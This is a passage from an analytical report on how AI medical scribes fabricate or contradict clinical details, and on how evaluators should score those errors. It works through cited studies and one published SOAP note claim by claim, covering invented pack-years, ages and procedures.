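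The case involved pre-programmed text, not generative AI, and the government alleged a deliberate scheme, whereas an AI scribe may invent a procedure by accident. But both records would contain a specific account of a procedure, and that account didn't come from the doctor. Reviewing the bill alone may not expose this, since Medicare generally pays claims without examining the medical records.

An examination can also take place without the person who signs the note. Report on Medicare Compliance describes some senior physicians at Vanderbilt University Medical Center who stayed out of the exam room while trainees saw the patients, then turned on the AI scribe for a briefing with the trainee and signed the resulting note. The center's compliance officer noticed that the documentation contained no conversation with the patient, and the center banned the practice. An evaluator who checked such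 a note against the recorded briefing might see support for every examination finding. But UTHealth Houston's suggested declaration, which begins "I personally performed the services described", would have been false in these cases.

### When a guideline supports a test nobody ordered

The procedure clause conflicts with the lenient rules in *Beyond Literal Summarization*, which allow the unspoken HbA1c order and specialist referral described earlier. The sample note's referral entry also includes upper endoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera into the stomach. Nobody mentioned this procedure, so it should count as an error under the floor.

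There is a reasonable case for the lenient rule, because doctors don't always state every step of a plan and a sensible addition can protect the patient. The sample note specifies treatment without penicillin if the test for *H. pylori* is positive. The doctor never said this, but the patient is allergic to penicillin and the standard treatment includes a related drug. Omitting the instruction would make the note more faithful to what the doctor said, but possibly less safe.

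The note is supposed to record what the doctor did, even if a guideline recommends more. If nobody ordered an HbA1c test, an entry saying it is on order may leave the patient and the next doctor waiting for a result that will never arrive. If the entry triggers a real order when the doctor signs, the patient may have a test that nobody discussed with them. Excusing invented steps because they match a guideline could also hide poor care. A hospital that audits its notes to check whether doctors follow diabetes guidelines would get a misleadingly good result if the AI scribe had filled in the missing steps.

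Phrases for normal findings, such as "hemodynamically stable" and "in no acute distress", create a similar conflict. "Hemodynamically stable" mostly summarizes blood pressure and pulse, so normal readings can support it. But "in no acute distress" describes how the patient looks, and someone in severe pain can have normal readings. The inference-aware judge accepted "Alert, in no acute distress" in the sample note on the grounds that vital signs were normal, but the transcript contains no vital signs.

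An evaluator could settle the conflict by applying the clause literally. Doctors would then have to add any step they had not said aloud. This is the simplest rule to check, but it could lead developers to remove useful reminders along with the invented content.

A less restrictive solution is to allow a suggestion only if the draft labels it as one. When Claude suggested home blood pressure monitoring for a patient with hypertension, Dennis called it "a good callout". The suggestion wasn't written as something she had already recommended, so it couldn't misstate the visit. The warning about penicillin would be just as useful if labeled as a suggestion.

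When the software adds a suggestion, the label has to make clear that the software added it, and the word "consider" does not do this. In a Plan section, "consider referral if symptoms persist" reads as the doctor's own fallback, and a later reader may assume that the patient knows about it.

| Entry, when nobody raised the test | Lenient rule | Procedure clause | Rule allowing labeled suggestions |
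|---|---|---|---|
| "HbA1c ordered" | Supported if clinically sensible | Error | Error |
| "Consider HbA1c" in the Plan | Supported if clinically sensible | Error | Error |
| "Not discussed in the visit: consider HbA1c" | Supported if clinically sensible | Unclear | Allowed as a suggestion |

Under the rule in the last column, an evaluator would judge suggestions separately, by whether they are good advice. Phrases that report normal findings need different treatment, because labelling an observation nobody made as a suggestion doesn't make it useful advice. The note can include a summary of stated readings, but it should include a description of the patient only after the doctor confirms it.

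As with suggested diagnoses, a scribe that offers its own recommendations is more likely to count as a medical device under Australian and British rules. Suggestions also need to stay labelled after the doctor signs the note. If the doctor signs the whole draft with one click, a suggestion can enter the record as part of the plan. A safer design would keep suggestions outside the note until the doctor accepts each one. Accepting "consider HbA1c" would add that suggestion to the plan, but "HbA1c ordered" would still have to wait until someone placed the order.

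## Contradictions, reversed denials and corrections

If a patient reports chest pain, "no chest pain" in the note is an error under any standard. It fails the literal standard because nobody said it, and the inference-aware standard because a clinician can't reasonably infer the opposite of what the patient reported. *CARE* (2026), which proposes a safety layer for medical summaries, uses a lenient rubric that accepts paraphrase, clinical interpretation and ordinary documentation conventions, but still marks contradictions and incorrect negations as unsupported.

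A doctor may have good reason to disbelieve a patient who denies drinking, but the note should then include both the denial and the doctor's doubts.

The safety floor rejects "any detail that directly contradicts a stated fact". To apply this clause, an evaluator has to decide whether two statements conflict and, if the sources disagree, which statement counts as the fact.

### Direct conflicts and reversed denials

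Two statements conflict if they can't both be true of the same person, body part and time. "Fever last week" and "no fever today" can both be true, so a note that includes both may be accurate.

In one consultation that Fox and colleagues examined, the patient reported inflamed knees and the clinician found swelling and redness, but the note recorded that the patient denied both. The researchers verified 16 findings of this type, from four consultations and two products, and 13 were graded critical.

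Reversals seem to be less common than inventions. *A multi-agent large language model (LLM) platform for structured medical anamnesis* tested software that takes patients' medical histories. The software made 58 errors across 100 scenarios, of which three reversed a finding and 18 added unsupported information. In the audit by Fox and colleagues, the search for reversed statements led to 24 verified findings, and the search for fabricated content led to 97.

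A note can also contradict the consultation without reversing a "yes" or "no". In *Evaluating the Quality and Safety of Ambient Digital Scribe Platforms*, Anderson, Mohan and colleagues (2025) played 14 simulated consultations to five scribes, and two clinicians rated the harm each error could cause. One scribe described a lethargic patient with diabetic ketoacidosis as alert. Lethargy can be a warning sign in this dangerous complication of diabetes.

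The same scribe made the only error that the clinicians rated as carrying a risk of death. A patient had pneumonia with sepsis, and the clinician planned immediate admission and a specific dose of an intravenous antibiotic. The note stated that admission would be considered and that antibiotics would start only after an infection was confirmed. Scribes can therefore understate firm decisions as well as overstate tentative diagnoses. An evaluator should treat "consider admission" as a contradiction when the clinician has already decided to admit the patient.

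Changing the urgency of advice can have a similar effect. In the audit by Fox and colleagues, a clinician told a patient to make contact urgently after sudden weight gain, but the note put this warning with the instructions for booking a routine appointment.

### Wrong relatives and inconsistent notes

Attribution errors are harder to classify. Kuhn (2026), in *From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation*, warns that software can record a relative's illness as the patient's own, or a clinician's question as something the patient reported. Translation errors can also name the wrong relative. In *Performance of Open-Source Large Language Models in Psychiatry*, a model translated the Korean word for "mother" as "grandmother", and the researchers counted this as a hallucination.

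Naming the wrong relative doesn't always contradict the source. If a patient reports that a grandmother had breast cancer and the note lists the mother instead, both women could have had it. The note contradicts the patient only if the patient also said that the mother never had cancer. Otherwise, it has invented one diagnosis and omitted another. An evaluator who relied only on the contradiction clause might pass the entry, but it should fail because nothing in the source supports the mother's diagnosis.

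In the wrong-relative case from the audit, the entry also contradicted the history section of the same note. An evaluator can spot this kind of conflict without a transcript, but needs the source to tell which entry is wrong. The incorrect entry still counts as an error when the correct one appears elsewhere in the note, because a doctor may read only one section. Fox and colleagues searched for notes that contradicted themselves and found 341 suspected errors, of which the reviewers upheld 26.

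### Denials of symptoms nobody discussed

The same words in a note can be accurate, contradictory or fabricated, depending on the conversation.

| In the consultation | "No chest pain" in the note |
|---|---|
| The patient said they had none | Supported |
| The patient reported chest pain | Contradiction |
| Nobody mentioned chest pain | Fabrication |
| The clinician asked, but the reply was inaudible | Fabrication |

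Draper and colleagues make the same distinction. They class "no chest pain" as a hallucination if nobody discussed chest pain, and errors that contradict the recording, such as a symptom lasting one week instead of one year, as factual inaccuracies. Doctors gave 18.8% of the hallucinations and 17.6% of the factual inaccuracies an average severity of at least 4 out of 5. Hallucinations were therefore about as likely as factual inaccuracies to be rated serious, but the study doesn't report separate ratings for invented denials.

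An invented denial can mislead the next doctor into thinking somebody asked about the symptom. But it isn't a drug, a diagnosis or a test, and it doesn't contradict anything, so none of the floor's four conditions clearly covers it. A lenient judge might accept it as a standard summary. An evaluator can close this gap by accepting a denial only if the patient said, when asked or unprompted, that they didn't have the symptom.

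Interpreters make this check harder. Rabotin, Aguilar and colleagues (2026), in *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes*, scripted five consultations in Spanish and English with 20 deliberate interpreter errors, then played the recordings to two scribes. In one scene, the clinician asked about bright red blood or black stools, which can be a sign of internal bleeding. The interpreter asked only about the blood, and the patient answered "No". Both scribes recorded that the patient denied black stools as well. An evaluator who understood only English would see the clinician's question followed by a "No", and would probably pass the note.

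In another scene, a patient reported poor hearing and ringing in one ear, but the interpreter mentioned only the ringing. One scribe wrote that the patient had "no other hearing problems". Nothing the interpreter said in English supported that denial, and it contradicts what the patient said in Spanish.

Rabotin and colleagues counted unsupported denials like these as interpreter errors that had reached the note, giving rates of 55% for one scribe and 60% for the other. Without the borderline cases, the rates fell to 45% and 55%. There were only 20 scripted errors, so reclassifying one or two can noticeably change the rates.

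### When an answer implies a complete list

In the sample consultation published with *Beyond Literal Summarization*, the doctor asks about "any known drug allergies", and the patient answers that penicillin once caused a rash. The paper classes an added allergy to sulfonamides, a group of drugs that includes some antibiotics, as a "direct contradiction" because the transcript has "penicillin only". The patient never says "only", so the paper is assuming that someone asked about all their allergies will list every one.

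That assumption is reasonable, but it's weaker than an explicit denial. One test is whether the patient could add the second allergy without taking anything back. "Penicillin. Oh, and sulfa drugs" only adds to the first answer, whereas a patient who had said "only penicillin" would have to correct it. By this test, the sulfonamide allergy in the note is unsupported but doesn't directly contradict the patient.

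Whether an invented claim counts as a contradiction can also depend on what the doctor asked. The paper treats an invented family history of colorectal cancer as a fabrication, not a contradiction, although the only family illness the patient mentioned was the father's ulcers. The difference from the allergy case makes sense because the doctor asked for all drug allergies, but nobody asked for a full family history. The paper doesn't explain its verdicts this way, so another evaluator could classify the same claims differently.

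If the transcript is the only source, the sulfonamide allergy is an error whether or not the evaluator treats the patient's answer as complete. If the patient's chart lists the allergy, an evaluator who treats the answer as complete would see a conflict, while one who treats it as possibly incomplete would see an allergy that the patient forgot to mention. The second reading is safer because patients do forget, and losing a real allergy warning could lead to a dangerous prescription. An implied complete list is a good reason to reject an allergy with no source, but not to remove one that the chart supports.

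For the same reason, a scribe that hears only "penicillin" should record the penicillin allergy without adding "no other drug allergies".

### When a speaker changes course

In an example from Abridge, a patient says they have taken Prozac for about two years, then corrects this to Lexapro, another antidepressant. The first draft of the note lists Prozac. That is an error, even though the transcript includes both names, because the patient's correction makes Lexapro the drug the note should list.

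Abridge's software can correct a flagged claim, delete it or dismiss the flag as a false alarm. Deleting the Prozac entry would remove the contradiction but leave out an antidepressant the patient takes, so the software needs to replace the drug's name.

The last statement doesn't always correct the earlier ones. A patient who reports taking Prozac and later switching to Lexapro has described two periods, and both statements are true. If a doctor prescribes one tablet a day and the patient then asks, "So, two a day?", the question doesn't change the prescription. Some answers are hard to interpret. Draper and colleagues quote a speaker who answered "no, no, no, no, yes", and suggest that ambiguous phrasing may be one reason scribes struggled with some consultations. If the rest of the conversation doesn't clarify such an answer, the note should mark it as unclear instead of using the last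 word.

Clinicians also change their minds aloud. In a simulated consultation from the audit by Fox and colleagues, a clinician proposed a thumb spica, a splint that keeps the thumb still, then immediately withdrew the suggestion and chose a wrist brace. Two products recorded the thumb spica as applied, which in some notes contradicted the plan section. The researchers couldn't place the error in their classification, which they had based on published types of scribe error. The clinician had mentioned the splint, so it wasn't invented, and the researchers didn't consider the error a reversed denial. The floor's contradiction clause can cover it because the notes recorded a splint that the clinician had explicitly ruled out.

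All 11 findings about the splint were graded critical, but they came from this one consultation and amount to about two distinct errors. They show that scribes can record withdrawn treatments as given, but not how often this happens.

Kuhn advises clinicians to say explicitly when an earlier dose, date, symptom or plan was wrong, restate the final version, and check that the draft reflects it. Speaking clearly may help, but the check is still necessary because the notes from two products were wrong about the splint even though the clinician had explicitly withdrawn the first choice.

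### When the conversation and the chart disagree

Scribes connected to a patient's record also have to handle disagreements between the patient and the chart. Fox and colleagues didn't give any product a patient record, so their audit can't show how scribes handle these conflicts. In Dai and colleagues' study of clinician feedback, an AI-written summary of the comments mentions diagnoses that conflicted with the patient's chart history but doesn't give a number.

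One possible rule is to trust the conversation. *Verification Turns Capability Gaps into Routing Decisions* (2026) uses a prompt for correcting draft SOAP notes that labels the original dialogue the "source of truth". This rule makes sense for checking a draft written from the dialogue, but a chart also contains information from other visits, including facts the patient may have forgotten.

Charts can also be wrong. *Patient Use of a Comment Function in Electronic Health Records* analyzed 1,655 comments that patients left on their records. About a third (590) concerned errors, corrections, missing information or disagreement, including one from a patient whose note listed the wrong foot. The comments can't show how often charts are wrong, because patients chose whether to comment and may have been mistaken.

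Suppose a patient reports taking 10 mg of lisinopril a day, but the chart lists 20 mg. Both could be correct if the doctor prescribed 20 mg and the patient has been taking half a tablet. A safe note would read "patient reports taking 10 mg daily; chart lists 20 mg; dose to be confirmed". An evaluator should accept it because it attributes each dose to its source and leaves the decision to the clinician. If the clinician confirms the dose during the visit, the note can record just that dose.

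The most reliable source depends on the fact. A laboratory report is usually better evidence of a past HbA1c result than the patient's memory, while the patient usually knows better whether they still take a drug. But a scribe shouldn't hide a disagreement by recording only the more reliable source. If the chart lists a penicillin allergy and the patient reports none, the note should keep the allergy warning and mention the patient's answer until a clinician has resolved the difference.

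A clinician's words and the interpreter's version can disagree in the same way. In one scene scripted by Rabotin and colleagues, the clinician told a patient to take two extra-strength Tylenol tablets every six hours, but the interpreter said every four. Both scribes recorded six hours, as the clinician had instructed. With 500 mg tablets, a patient who followed the interpreter could take up to 6 g a day instead of 4 g, and neither note would record the discrepancy.

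## The rule applied to one published note

The appendix to *Beyond Literal Summarization* includes the whole consultation about burning stomach pain and the SOAP note that a language model wrote from it, so readers can check each claim in the note against what the doctor and patient said. The main points of the visit are correct in the note, but several details have no source in the conversation.

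### Marking the claims

The note contains 48 claims, counting repeated statements once. Vachhani and colleagues published their two judges' verdicts on some of these claims, occasionally in slightly different wording, and a dagger (†) marks any that appear in the tables below. All other verdicts, including every floor-first one, come from a separate analysis that applies the printed rules by hand, with the transcript as the only source.

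- **Literal:** the transcript must contain the claim in the same or plainly equivalent everyday words. Medical terms for a patient's own words fail, as they did with the paper's literal judge.
- **Inference-aware:** the claim goes through the paper's five steps in their printed order, and plausible additions get the same benefit of the doubt that the paper's judge gave them.
- **Floor-first:** the four conditions of the safety floor come before the five steps, so a plausible guess can't excuse an invented quantity or test.

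Twenty-nine of the 48 claims pass all three standards. They include the three-week history, the ibuprofen dose, the findings when the doctor pressed on the stomach, and the three tests the doctor ordered. The first table shows one of the 29, the unnamed proton pump inhibitor, and eight claims that fail only the literal standard.

| In the note | In the transcript | Literal | Inference-aware | Floor-first |
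|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initiate proton pump inhibitor | "a proton pump inhibitor" | Supported | Supported | Supported |
| Lisinopril † | Zestril | Error | Supported | Supported |
| Pain radiates retrosternally (behind the breastbone) † | The burning "goes up into my chest" | Error | Supported | Supported |
| Heartburn | The same remark | Error | Supported | Supported |
| Nausea without emesis † | Some nausea, no vomiting | Error | Supported | Supported |
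| Denies dysphagia, hematemesis, melena and hematochezia † | Swallowing is fine; no blood in vomit or stool, no black stools | Error | Supported | Supported |
| Family history of peptic ulcer disease | Father had "stomach problems, ulcers" | Error | Supported | Supported |
| Peptic ulcer disease † | Symptoms, ibuprofen use, father's ulcers, *H. pylori* test | Error | Supported | Supported |
| Gastroesophageal reflux disease (GERD) † | Burning that rises into the chest, pain at night | Error | Supported | Supported |

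Most of the errors in this note under a literal reading are rewordings that any clinician would accept. The proton pump inhibitor never counts as an error because its description in the note is no more specific than what the doctor said.

The two diagnoses are less secure because the note lists them as settled, while the symptoms only make them plausible. Vachhani and colleagues defend GERD as a "valid differential", meaning one candidate among several. Plausibility is all the floor requires, but an evaluator who also checked the note's certainty against the evidence would reject both entries as written and accept "possible peptic ulcer disease or GERD".

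Clinicians also turn tentative remarks into firm diagnoses when they write notes themselves. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* compared 98 clinician-written reference notes with their transcripts and found at least one material discrepancy in every note. Missing facts were the most common kind, but some notes overstated certainty, as when "i think you've got a little contusion" became a definite contusion.

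The father's ulcers may be another example. The printed line breaks off at "ulcers I", and the next word was probably "think". Two other lines in the transcript also stop early, but judging from context, the missing words probably don't include the patient's age or how much he smoked.

### Claims that the transcript does not clearly support

The remaining 11 claims all fail the literal standard, but only one fails the inference-aware standard.

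| In the note | In the transcript | Literal | Inference-aware | Floor-first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 54-year-old | No age | Error | Error | Error |
| Pain frequently wakes him | It "sometimes wakes me up" | Error | Supported | Error (frequency) |
| Ibuprofen often taken without food | With food "sometimes, but not always" | Error | Supported | Unclear |
| About one glass of wine nightly | "most evenings" | Error | Supported | Unclear |
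| 15 pack-year smoking history | "Smoked for about fifteen years" | Error | Supported | Error (amount smoked) |
| Alert, in no acute distress † | No such observation and no vital signs | Error | Supported | Error |
| Monitor blood pressure | Hypertension, but no plan to monitor it | Error | Supported | Error (test) |
| Reassess in 4–8 weeks | "Follow up in four weeks" | Error | Supported | Error (duration) |
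| Non-penicillin treatment if *H. pylori* is found † | Penicillin allergy and a test order | Error | Supported | Unclear |
| Consider gastroenterology referral † | Not mentioned | Error | Supported | Unclear |
| Consider upper endoscopy | Not mentioned | Error | Supported | Error (procedure) |

Changing one word, from "sometimes" to "frequently", makes the symptom worse than the patient described, and a later reader may use that symptom to judge the diagnosis. The inference-aware judge could easily miss the change because its checking procedure stops once a search finds that the pain wakes the patient.

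The food and wine entries are harder to judge. If the patient takes ibuprofen with food only sometimes, he may well often take it without food. "Nightly" is stronger than "most evenings", though "about" softens the entry a little. These details can also change further with each retelling. The introduction to *Beyond Literal Summarization* presents a patient with a nearly identical history, whose six months of daily ibuprofen use is described simply as "without food".

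The doctor asked the patient to return in four weeks, or sooner if necessary. The note includes that instruction, but the same sentence also has "Reassess in 4-8 weeks". The longer range may come from standard practice, since a first course of a proton pump inhibitor often lasts four to eight weeks. Someone booking the appointment from this note could choose week eight without noticing a mistake.

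Upper endoscopy and blood pressure monitoring both breach the procedure clause. The referral is harder to classify, because sending a patient to a specialist isn't clearly a procedure or a test. The advice to avoid penicillin doesn't clearly breach the floor either, because it isn't an instruction to give a drug and it follows from a stated allergy.

None of the floor's conditions covers "Alert, in no acute distress", so the five steps apply. The phrase fails them because the transcript has no vital signs to support it.

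### Where the age could have come from

The patient's age is also outside the floor's four conditions, but it still fails at the last step because nothing in the conversation suggests the patient is 54. Burning stomach pain and a bad knee can occur at many ages.

The most obvious legitimate source for the age is the patient's chart, which the doctor consults during the visit and which would normally include a date of birth. If the model received the chart, the age may be correct. However, Vachhani and colleagues define the task as writing a note from the transcript and don't mention giving the model a chart. They also anonymized the transcripts, so they may have removed an age from a heading in the original file before publication.

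The model may also have invented the age. *Hallucinations and Key Information Extraction in Medical Texts* (2025) found that the language model Qwen2.5 gave a patient's age as 45 in a summary of a hospital report that contained no age, and classed this as an unsupported fact. The printed note doesn't show which explanation is right, so an evaluator should mark the age as unsupported by the transcript and change the verdict if a chart confirms that age.

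### What "15 pack-years" adds

A pack-year is equivalent to smoking 20 cigarettes a day for a year:

pack-years = packs per day × years of smoking

The patient said how many years he had smoked, but nobody asked how much. The note's figure is correct only if he averaged one pack a day.

| Cigarettes a day | Packs a day | Pack-years after 15 years | At least 20? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5 | 7.5 | No |
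| 20 | 1 | 15 | No |
| 27 | 1.35 | 20.25 | Yes |
| 40 | 2 | 30 | Yes |

The last column matters because American guidelines use 20 pack-years to decide who should have yearly CT scans for lung cancer. In its *Final Recommendation Statement* (2021), the US Preventive Services Task Force, an independent panel of experts, recommends screening adults aged 50 to 80 who have a history of at least 20 pack-years and either still smoke or quit within the past 15 years. A 54-year-old who quit about ten years ago meets the conditions on age and quitting, so his eligibility depends on his pack-years.

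At 15 pack-years, he doesn't qualify for screening. If he smoked two packs a day, he has 30 pack-years and should be offered it. A doctor who relied on the note would have no reason to do so, and in about five years the task force's limit on time since quitting will exclude him. If he smoked a pack a day or less, he still wouldn't qualify, because the correct figure would also be below 20. The invented number therefore causes harm only if he smoked more than that, and the transcript doesn't show whether he did.

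The patient's approximate answers could also matter near the threshold. "About fifteen years" could mean 15 or 16 years of smoking. At 25 cigarettes a day, 15 years comes to 18.75 pack-years and 16 years to exactly 20.

Other American criteria would give the invented figure more or less weight:

- The American Cancer Society's *Lung Cancer* page has the same age range and 20 pack-year minimum, but no limit on the time since quitting. A wrong figure could therefore keep this patient from screening for much longer.
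- Medicare covers screening from age 50 to 77, with the same smoking criteria as the task force, under CMS's *National Coverage Analysis (NCA) Proposed Decision Memo*, which despite its title contains the final decision of February 2022. The medical record must document that the patient is eligible.
- The National Comprehensive Cancer Network, a group of US cancer centers, recently added an option based on at least 20 years of smoking, whatever the amount, according to The Hospitalist's *Simpler Screening Criteria Could Catch More Lung Cancers*. Fifteen years would not be enough under this option, so the invented figure would make no difference to it.

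One reason for using years alone is that patients struggle to remember how much they smoked over several decades. An analysis of more than 980,000 US veterans, reported in The Hospitalist, estimated that a 20-year rule would make 87% of those with a smoking history eligible, compared with 68% under the task force's criteria. The share of lung cancers that screening could miss would fall from 13% to 4%. The veterans had smoked far more than the general population, so the gain in the general population may differ.

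Pack-year entries in medical records are already often missing or inaccurate, according to *Estimating Pack-Year Eligibility for Lung Cancer Screening*. In *Lung cancer screening completion rates and neighborhood disadvantage among primary care patients*, the researchers couldn't work out how many patients were eligible because so much smoking data was missing. The reviewers in *Bridging Mammography and Lung Cancer Screening* needed a standard procedure for handling pack-year totals that differed between notes about the same patient.

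A scribe that fills such gaps with guesses would make these records more complete but no more accurate. A blank at least gives the next doctor a reason to ask. A faithful entry for this patient would be "smoked for about 15 years, quit about 10 years ago; amount not discussed".

### How the error rate moves

The same 48 claims produce very different error rates.

| Standard | Errors | Rate | Rate if a chart confirms the age |
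|---|---|---|---|
| Literal | 19 | 39.6% | 37.5% |
| Inference-aware | 1 | 2.1% | 0% |
| Floor-first, clear errors only | 7 | 14.6% | 12.5% |
| Floor-first, with the four unclear claims | 11 | 22.9% | 20.8% |

Five of the seven clear floor-first errors breach one of the floor's four conditions. The other two, the patient's age and the description of the patient as alert and in no distress, fail at the last of the five steps. If the evaluator also rejected the two diagnoses as stated too firmly, there would be nine clear errors, or 18.8%.

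The count of one inference-aware error is a low estimate. A careful judge might detect that "pack-year" isn't just the medical term for a year of smoking, or that eight weeks isn't four. But the printed steps don't require these checks, and each claim partly matches the transcript, so the judge could stop searching once it finds that match.

The rates also depend on how the evaluator splits the note into claims. The table counts the four denied symptoms as one claim. Counting them separately would raise the literal rate to 43.1%, because all four use medical terms, and lower the floor-first rate to 13.7%, because all four are sound. The standards would still rank in the same order, since every inference-aware error is also a floor-first error and every floor-first error is also a literal one.

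A single note can't show how often scribes make these mistakes, and the paper's judges might have given different verdicts on the claims the paper doesn't report. But this note does show that a note can do well under a lenient standard and still contain several details that the floor is meant to catch.

The paper's comparison of its judges doesn't test them on these details. The two fabrications in its claim-by-claim table, the family history of colorectal cancer and the sulfonamide allergy, don't appear in the printed note. The table also has "postprandial and nocturnal pain" where the note has "worsening after meals and at night", and it includes the penicillin rash, which the note leaves out.

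Vachhani and colleagues refer readers to the printed note for this comparison, but they may have used a different draft, or reworded some claims and added others as illustrations. Both fabrications are also easier to reject than the errors in the printed note. Nothing in the conversation resembles a relative with bowel cancer, whereas the pack-years have some basis because the patient did smoke for fifteen years. The table doesn't show either judge rejecting the pack-years, the 4–8 weeks, "frequently", the blood pressure checks or the endoscopy.

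## Why these categories mark the safety boundary and how a breach is scored

Some of the unsupported details in the published note, such as the smoking total, could do much more harm than others, such as the 4–8 week follow-up. Both count as errors under the safety floor, because errors are defined by the type of claim and not by the likely harm. Vachhani and colleagues don't grade errors by harm, so the justification for these categories has to come from another source.

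### The case for a fixed list

Other people act on the drugs, doses, diagnoses and tests recorded in a medical note. A pharmacist dispenses what the plan lists, and a doctor who reads that a test was normal may not repeat it. In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) had 50 doctors check every sentence of 450 notes, most of them written by the language model GPT-4. Invented statements that could change a patient's diagnosis or treatment were most common in the Plan section.

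Errors in these entries can also look right. Somil and colleagues point out that if software reads a dose of 50 as 500, the result reaches the pharmacist "looking exactly like a correct reading". Some scribe errors are easier to spot. *Transforming Cardiology with AI*, an account of using a scribe in a cardiology clinic, reports that the scribe changed the stomach drug pantoprazole to "plantenzorg", Dutch for plant care. But it also wrote "Advice: continue chemotherapy" after a patient described their cancer history. The clinicians caught both errors, though a tired reader might have missed the second.

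Clinicians often change names, medication doses and the specifics of tests and procedures in AI-drafted notes, according to *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* In *Ambient AI in primary care*, a survey of UK general practitioners, 44% of those who used scribes reported finding errors in 10–30% of their notes, and 52% considered the errors insignificant or minor. Those answers cover only the errors the doctors noticed, and a plausible wrong dose is among the easiest to miss.

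An error that gets through can stay in the record for years. Clinicians who took part in *Copy Tools in the Electronic Health Record* admitted copying old text forward without updating it, and warned that this could carry a treatment plan into a later note when it no longer suited the patient. *Patient and caregiver perceptions of electronic health records interoperability in the NHS* reports that wrong information "followed" patients through their care. *Frequency and Types of Patient-Reported Errors* cites evidence that at least half of electronic records may contain an error, often about medications. Errors were spreading this way before AI scribes arrived, and an invented dose can spread the same way.

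Finally, an evaluator can check these claims without estimating harm. For "metformin 500 mg twice daily", the evaluator only has to check whether the claim has a source. In the audit by Fox and colleagues, hostile reviewers upheld suspected dose errors far more often than suspected overstatements.

Many other claims share one or two of these features. An invented patient name can look plausible and persist, but it rarely changes a prescription. An invented allergy has all of them, since it rules out drugs, looks ordinary, can stay on the allergy list indefinitely, and can be checked against the transcript. The floor doesn't list allergies, but the argument for listing doses applies equally well to them.

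### How often each kind of error is serious

If the safety floor is in the right place, false statements should be more dangerous than other errors. Three studies graded errors by the harm they could do. In the Bristol study of seven scribes by Draper and colleagues, four doctors rated each error from 1 to 5, and an average of at least 4 counts as serious in the table. Asgari and colleagues called an error major if it could change the patient's diagnosis or management if left uncorrected. Taylor and colleagues had physicians rate errors in their own patients' notes from 0 to 5, and ratings of 4 and 5 count as serious in the table.

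| Study | Kind of error | Errors | Serious | Share serious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draper and colleagues | Hallucinations | 16 | 3 | 18.8% |
| | Factual inaccuracies | 17 | 3 | 17.6% |
| | Omissions | 171 | 9 | 5.3% |
| Asgari and colleagues | Hallucinations | 191 | 84 | 44.0% |
| | Omissions | 1,712 | 286 | 16.7% |
| Taylor and colleagues | Hallucinations | 41 | 9 | 22.0% |
| | Accidental inclusions | 33 | 5 | 15.2% |
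| | Omissions | 64 | 7 | 10.9% |

Draper and colleagues published percentages, and the counts shown for their study are the whole numbers that fit them. These counts are so small that if the doctors had rated one hallucination differently, the share of serious ones would have been 12.5% or 25%. But in all three studies, a hallucination was between two and three and a half times as likely to be serious as an omission.

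Omissions were so common in the first two studies that they still made up most of the serious errors. They accounted for nine of the 15 in Bristol (60%) and 286 of the 370 in the study by Asgari and colleagues (77%). The other six in Bristol were facts that the scribes invented or misreported.

In the California pilot by Taylor and colleagues, by contrast, omissions made up only seven of the 21 serious errors in the table. The method probably explains part of the difference. The physicians answered one survey question about each kind of error, so a note with five omissions counted once. They also relied on memory, typically about four hours after the visit, and a doctor who has forgotten a detail won't notice that it is missing. The doctors recruited by Asgari and colleagues instead went through each transcript sentence by sentence.

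The number of omissions also depends on how developers set up the software. Asgari and colleagues tried different prompts on the same consultations. One prompt produced 61 major omissions in 25 notes, more than a fifth of the study's total, and a revised version produced none. All of the researchers worked for Tortus AI, a company with its own note-writing product, and they tested only one model, so their totals are weak evidence about scribes in general.

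These comparisons support a rule against false statements in general. They don't show that an invented dose is worse than an invented job, because none of the studies reports how severe errors were by topic. The examples that Taylor and colleagues published for each rating offer a rough test. Of the seven rated 4 or 5, two were omissions. The other five would all count as errors under the floor because each gave a wrong drug, dose or diagnosis, such as an instruction, never part of the plan, to start aspirin for ankle pain.

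The floor would also catch all six examples rated 2, including a heart tracing reported as an ultrasound scan of the heart and a blood test listed as due at the wrong time. The researchers chose the examples as illustrations, so the examples can't show how often each kind of error occurs. But they suggest that the floor catches most dangerous false statements and many milder ones.

### What the floor leaves out

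An omission can be as dangerous as anything on the list. In the California pilot, one physician gave a 5 to a note that left out a CT scan the clinician had discussed. Another gave a 4 to a note that left out the patient's account of weight loss, fatigue and a change of medication. In Bristol, scribes commonly dropped details that are often the reason for the visit, including stress at work, a patient's fear of dementia or cancer, and the effects of a medication.

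Omissions also make the draft harder to review, because the doctor has to recall the conversation to notice them. *Knowledge Graph-Augmented Ambient AI for Clinical Note Generation* (2026) argues that this brings back part of the paperwork that scribes are supposed to remove.

The floor also misses some false statements. Fox and colleagues found a note that called a patient "a 32-year-old woman" after he had given his name as John Smith. The reviewers rated 49 of the 93 findings about invented names and sexes as highly important. A patient's sex affects which diagnoses a doctor considers and whether a drug's safety in pregnancy matters, but the floor covers errors about sex only if the conversation had established the patient's sex.

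### Judging by category or by harm

An evaluator could judge each error by the harm it might do instead of using the list. Abridge grades unsupported claims this way. A claim is major if most clinicians would agree that it would probably worsen care or has a real chance of causing substantial harm. It is moderate if it could plausibly affect care but is unlikely to cause substantial harm, and minimal if it would make little or no difference.

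*A Scientific Framework for Evaluating AI-Generated Clinical Note Quality*, from the Australian scribe vendor Lyrebird Health, has three similar grades, with "safety-critical" at the top. Its examples of safety-critical errors include a dose that is wrong by a factor of ten or more. Abridge, by contrast, gives a slight error in dose or frequency as an example of the most severe kind of error, because it is hard to detect.

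Both companies have a point, since the danger of an error depends on two things:

expected harm = chance that nobody notices × harm if nobody notices

Suppose a tenfold overdose would do 10 units of harm but readers miss it only 5% of the time, while a doubled dose would do 2 units and readers miss it half the time. The expected harm is 0.5 units for the tenfold overdose and 1.0 for the doubled dose. These figures are invented, and a tenfold overdose of a drug like insulin could do enough harm to reverse the result. But an evaluator who reserves the top severity grade for enormous errors may overlook the ones that reach patients most often.

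Asgari and colleagues use the same idea to judge a whole system. They combine the likelihood of an error with its worst consequence, on a grid adapted from medical device safety. Likelihood runs from very low (errors in under 1% of notes) to very high (more than 90%), and consequences run from minor upset to the death of several patients. The grid can help a hospital decide whether to adopt a scribe, but it is less useful for a single note, because the error has already happened.

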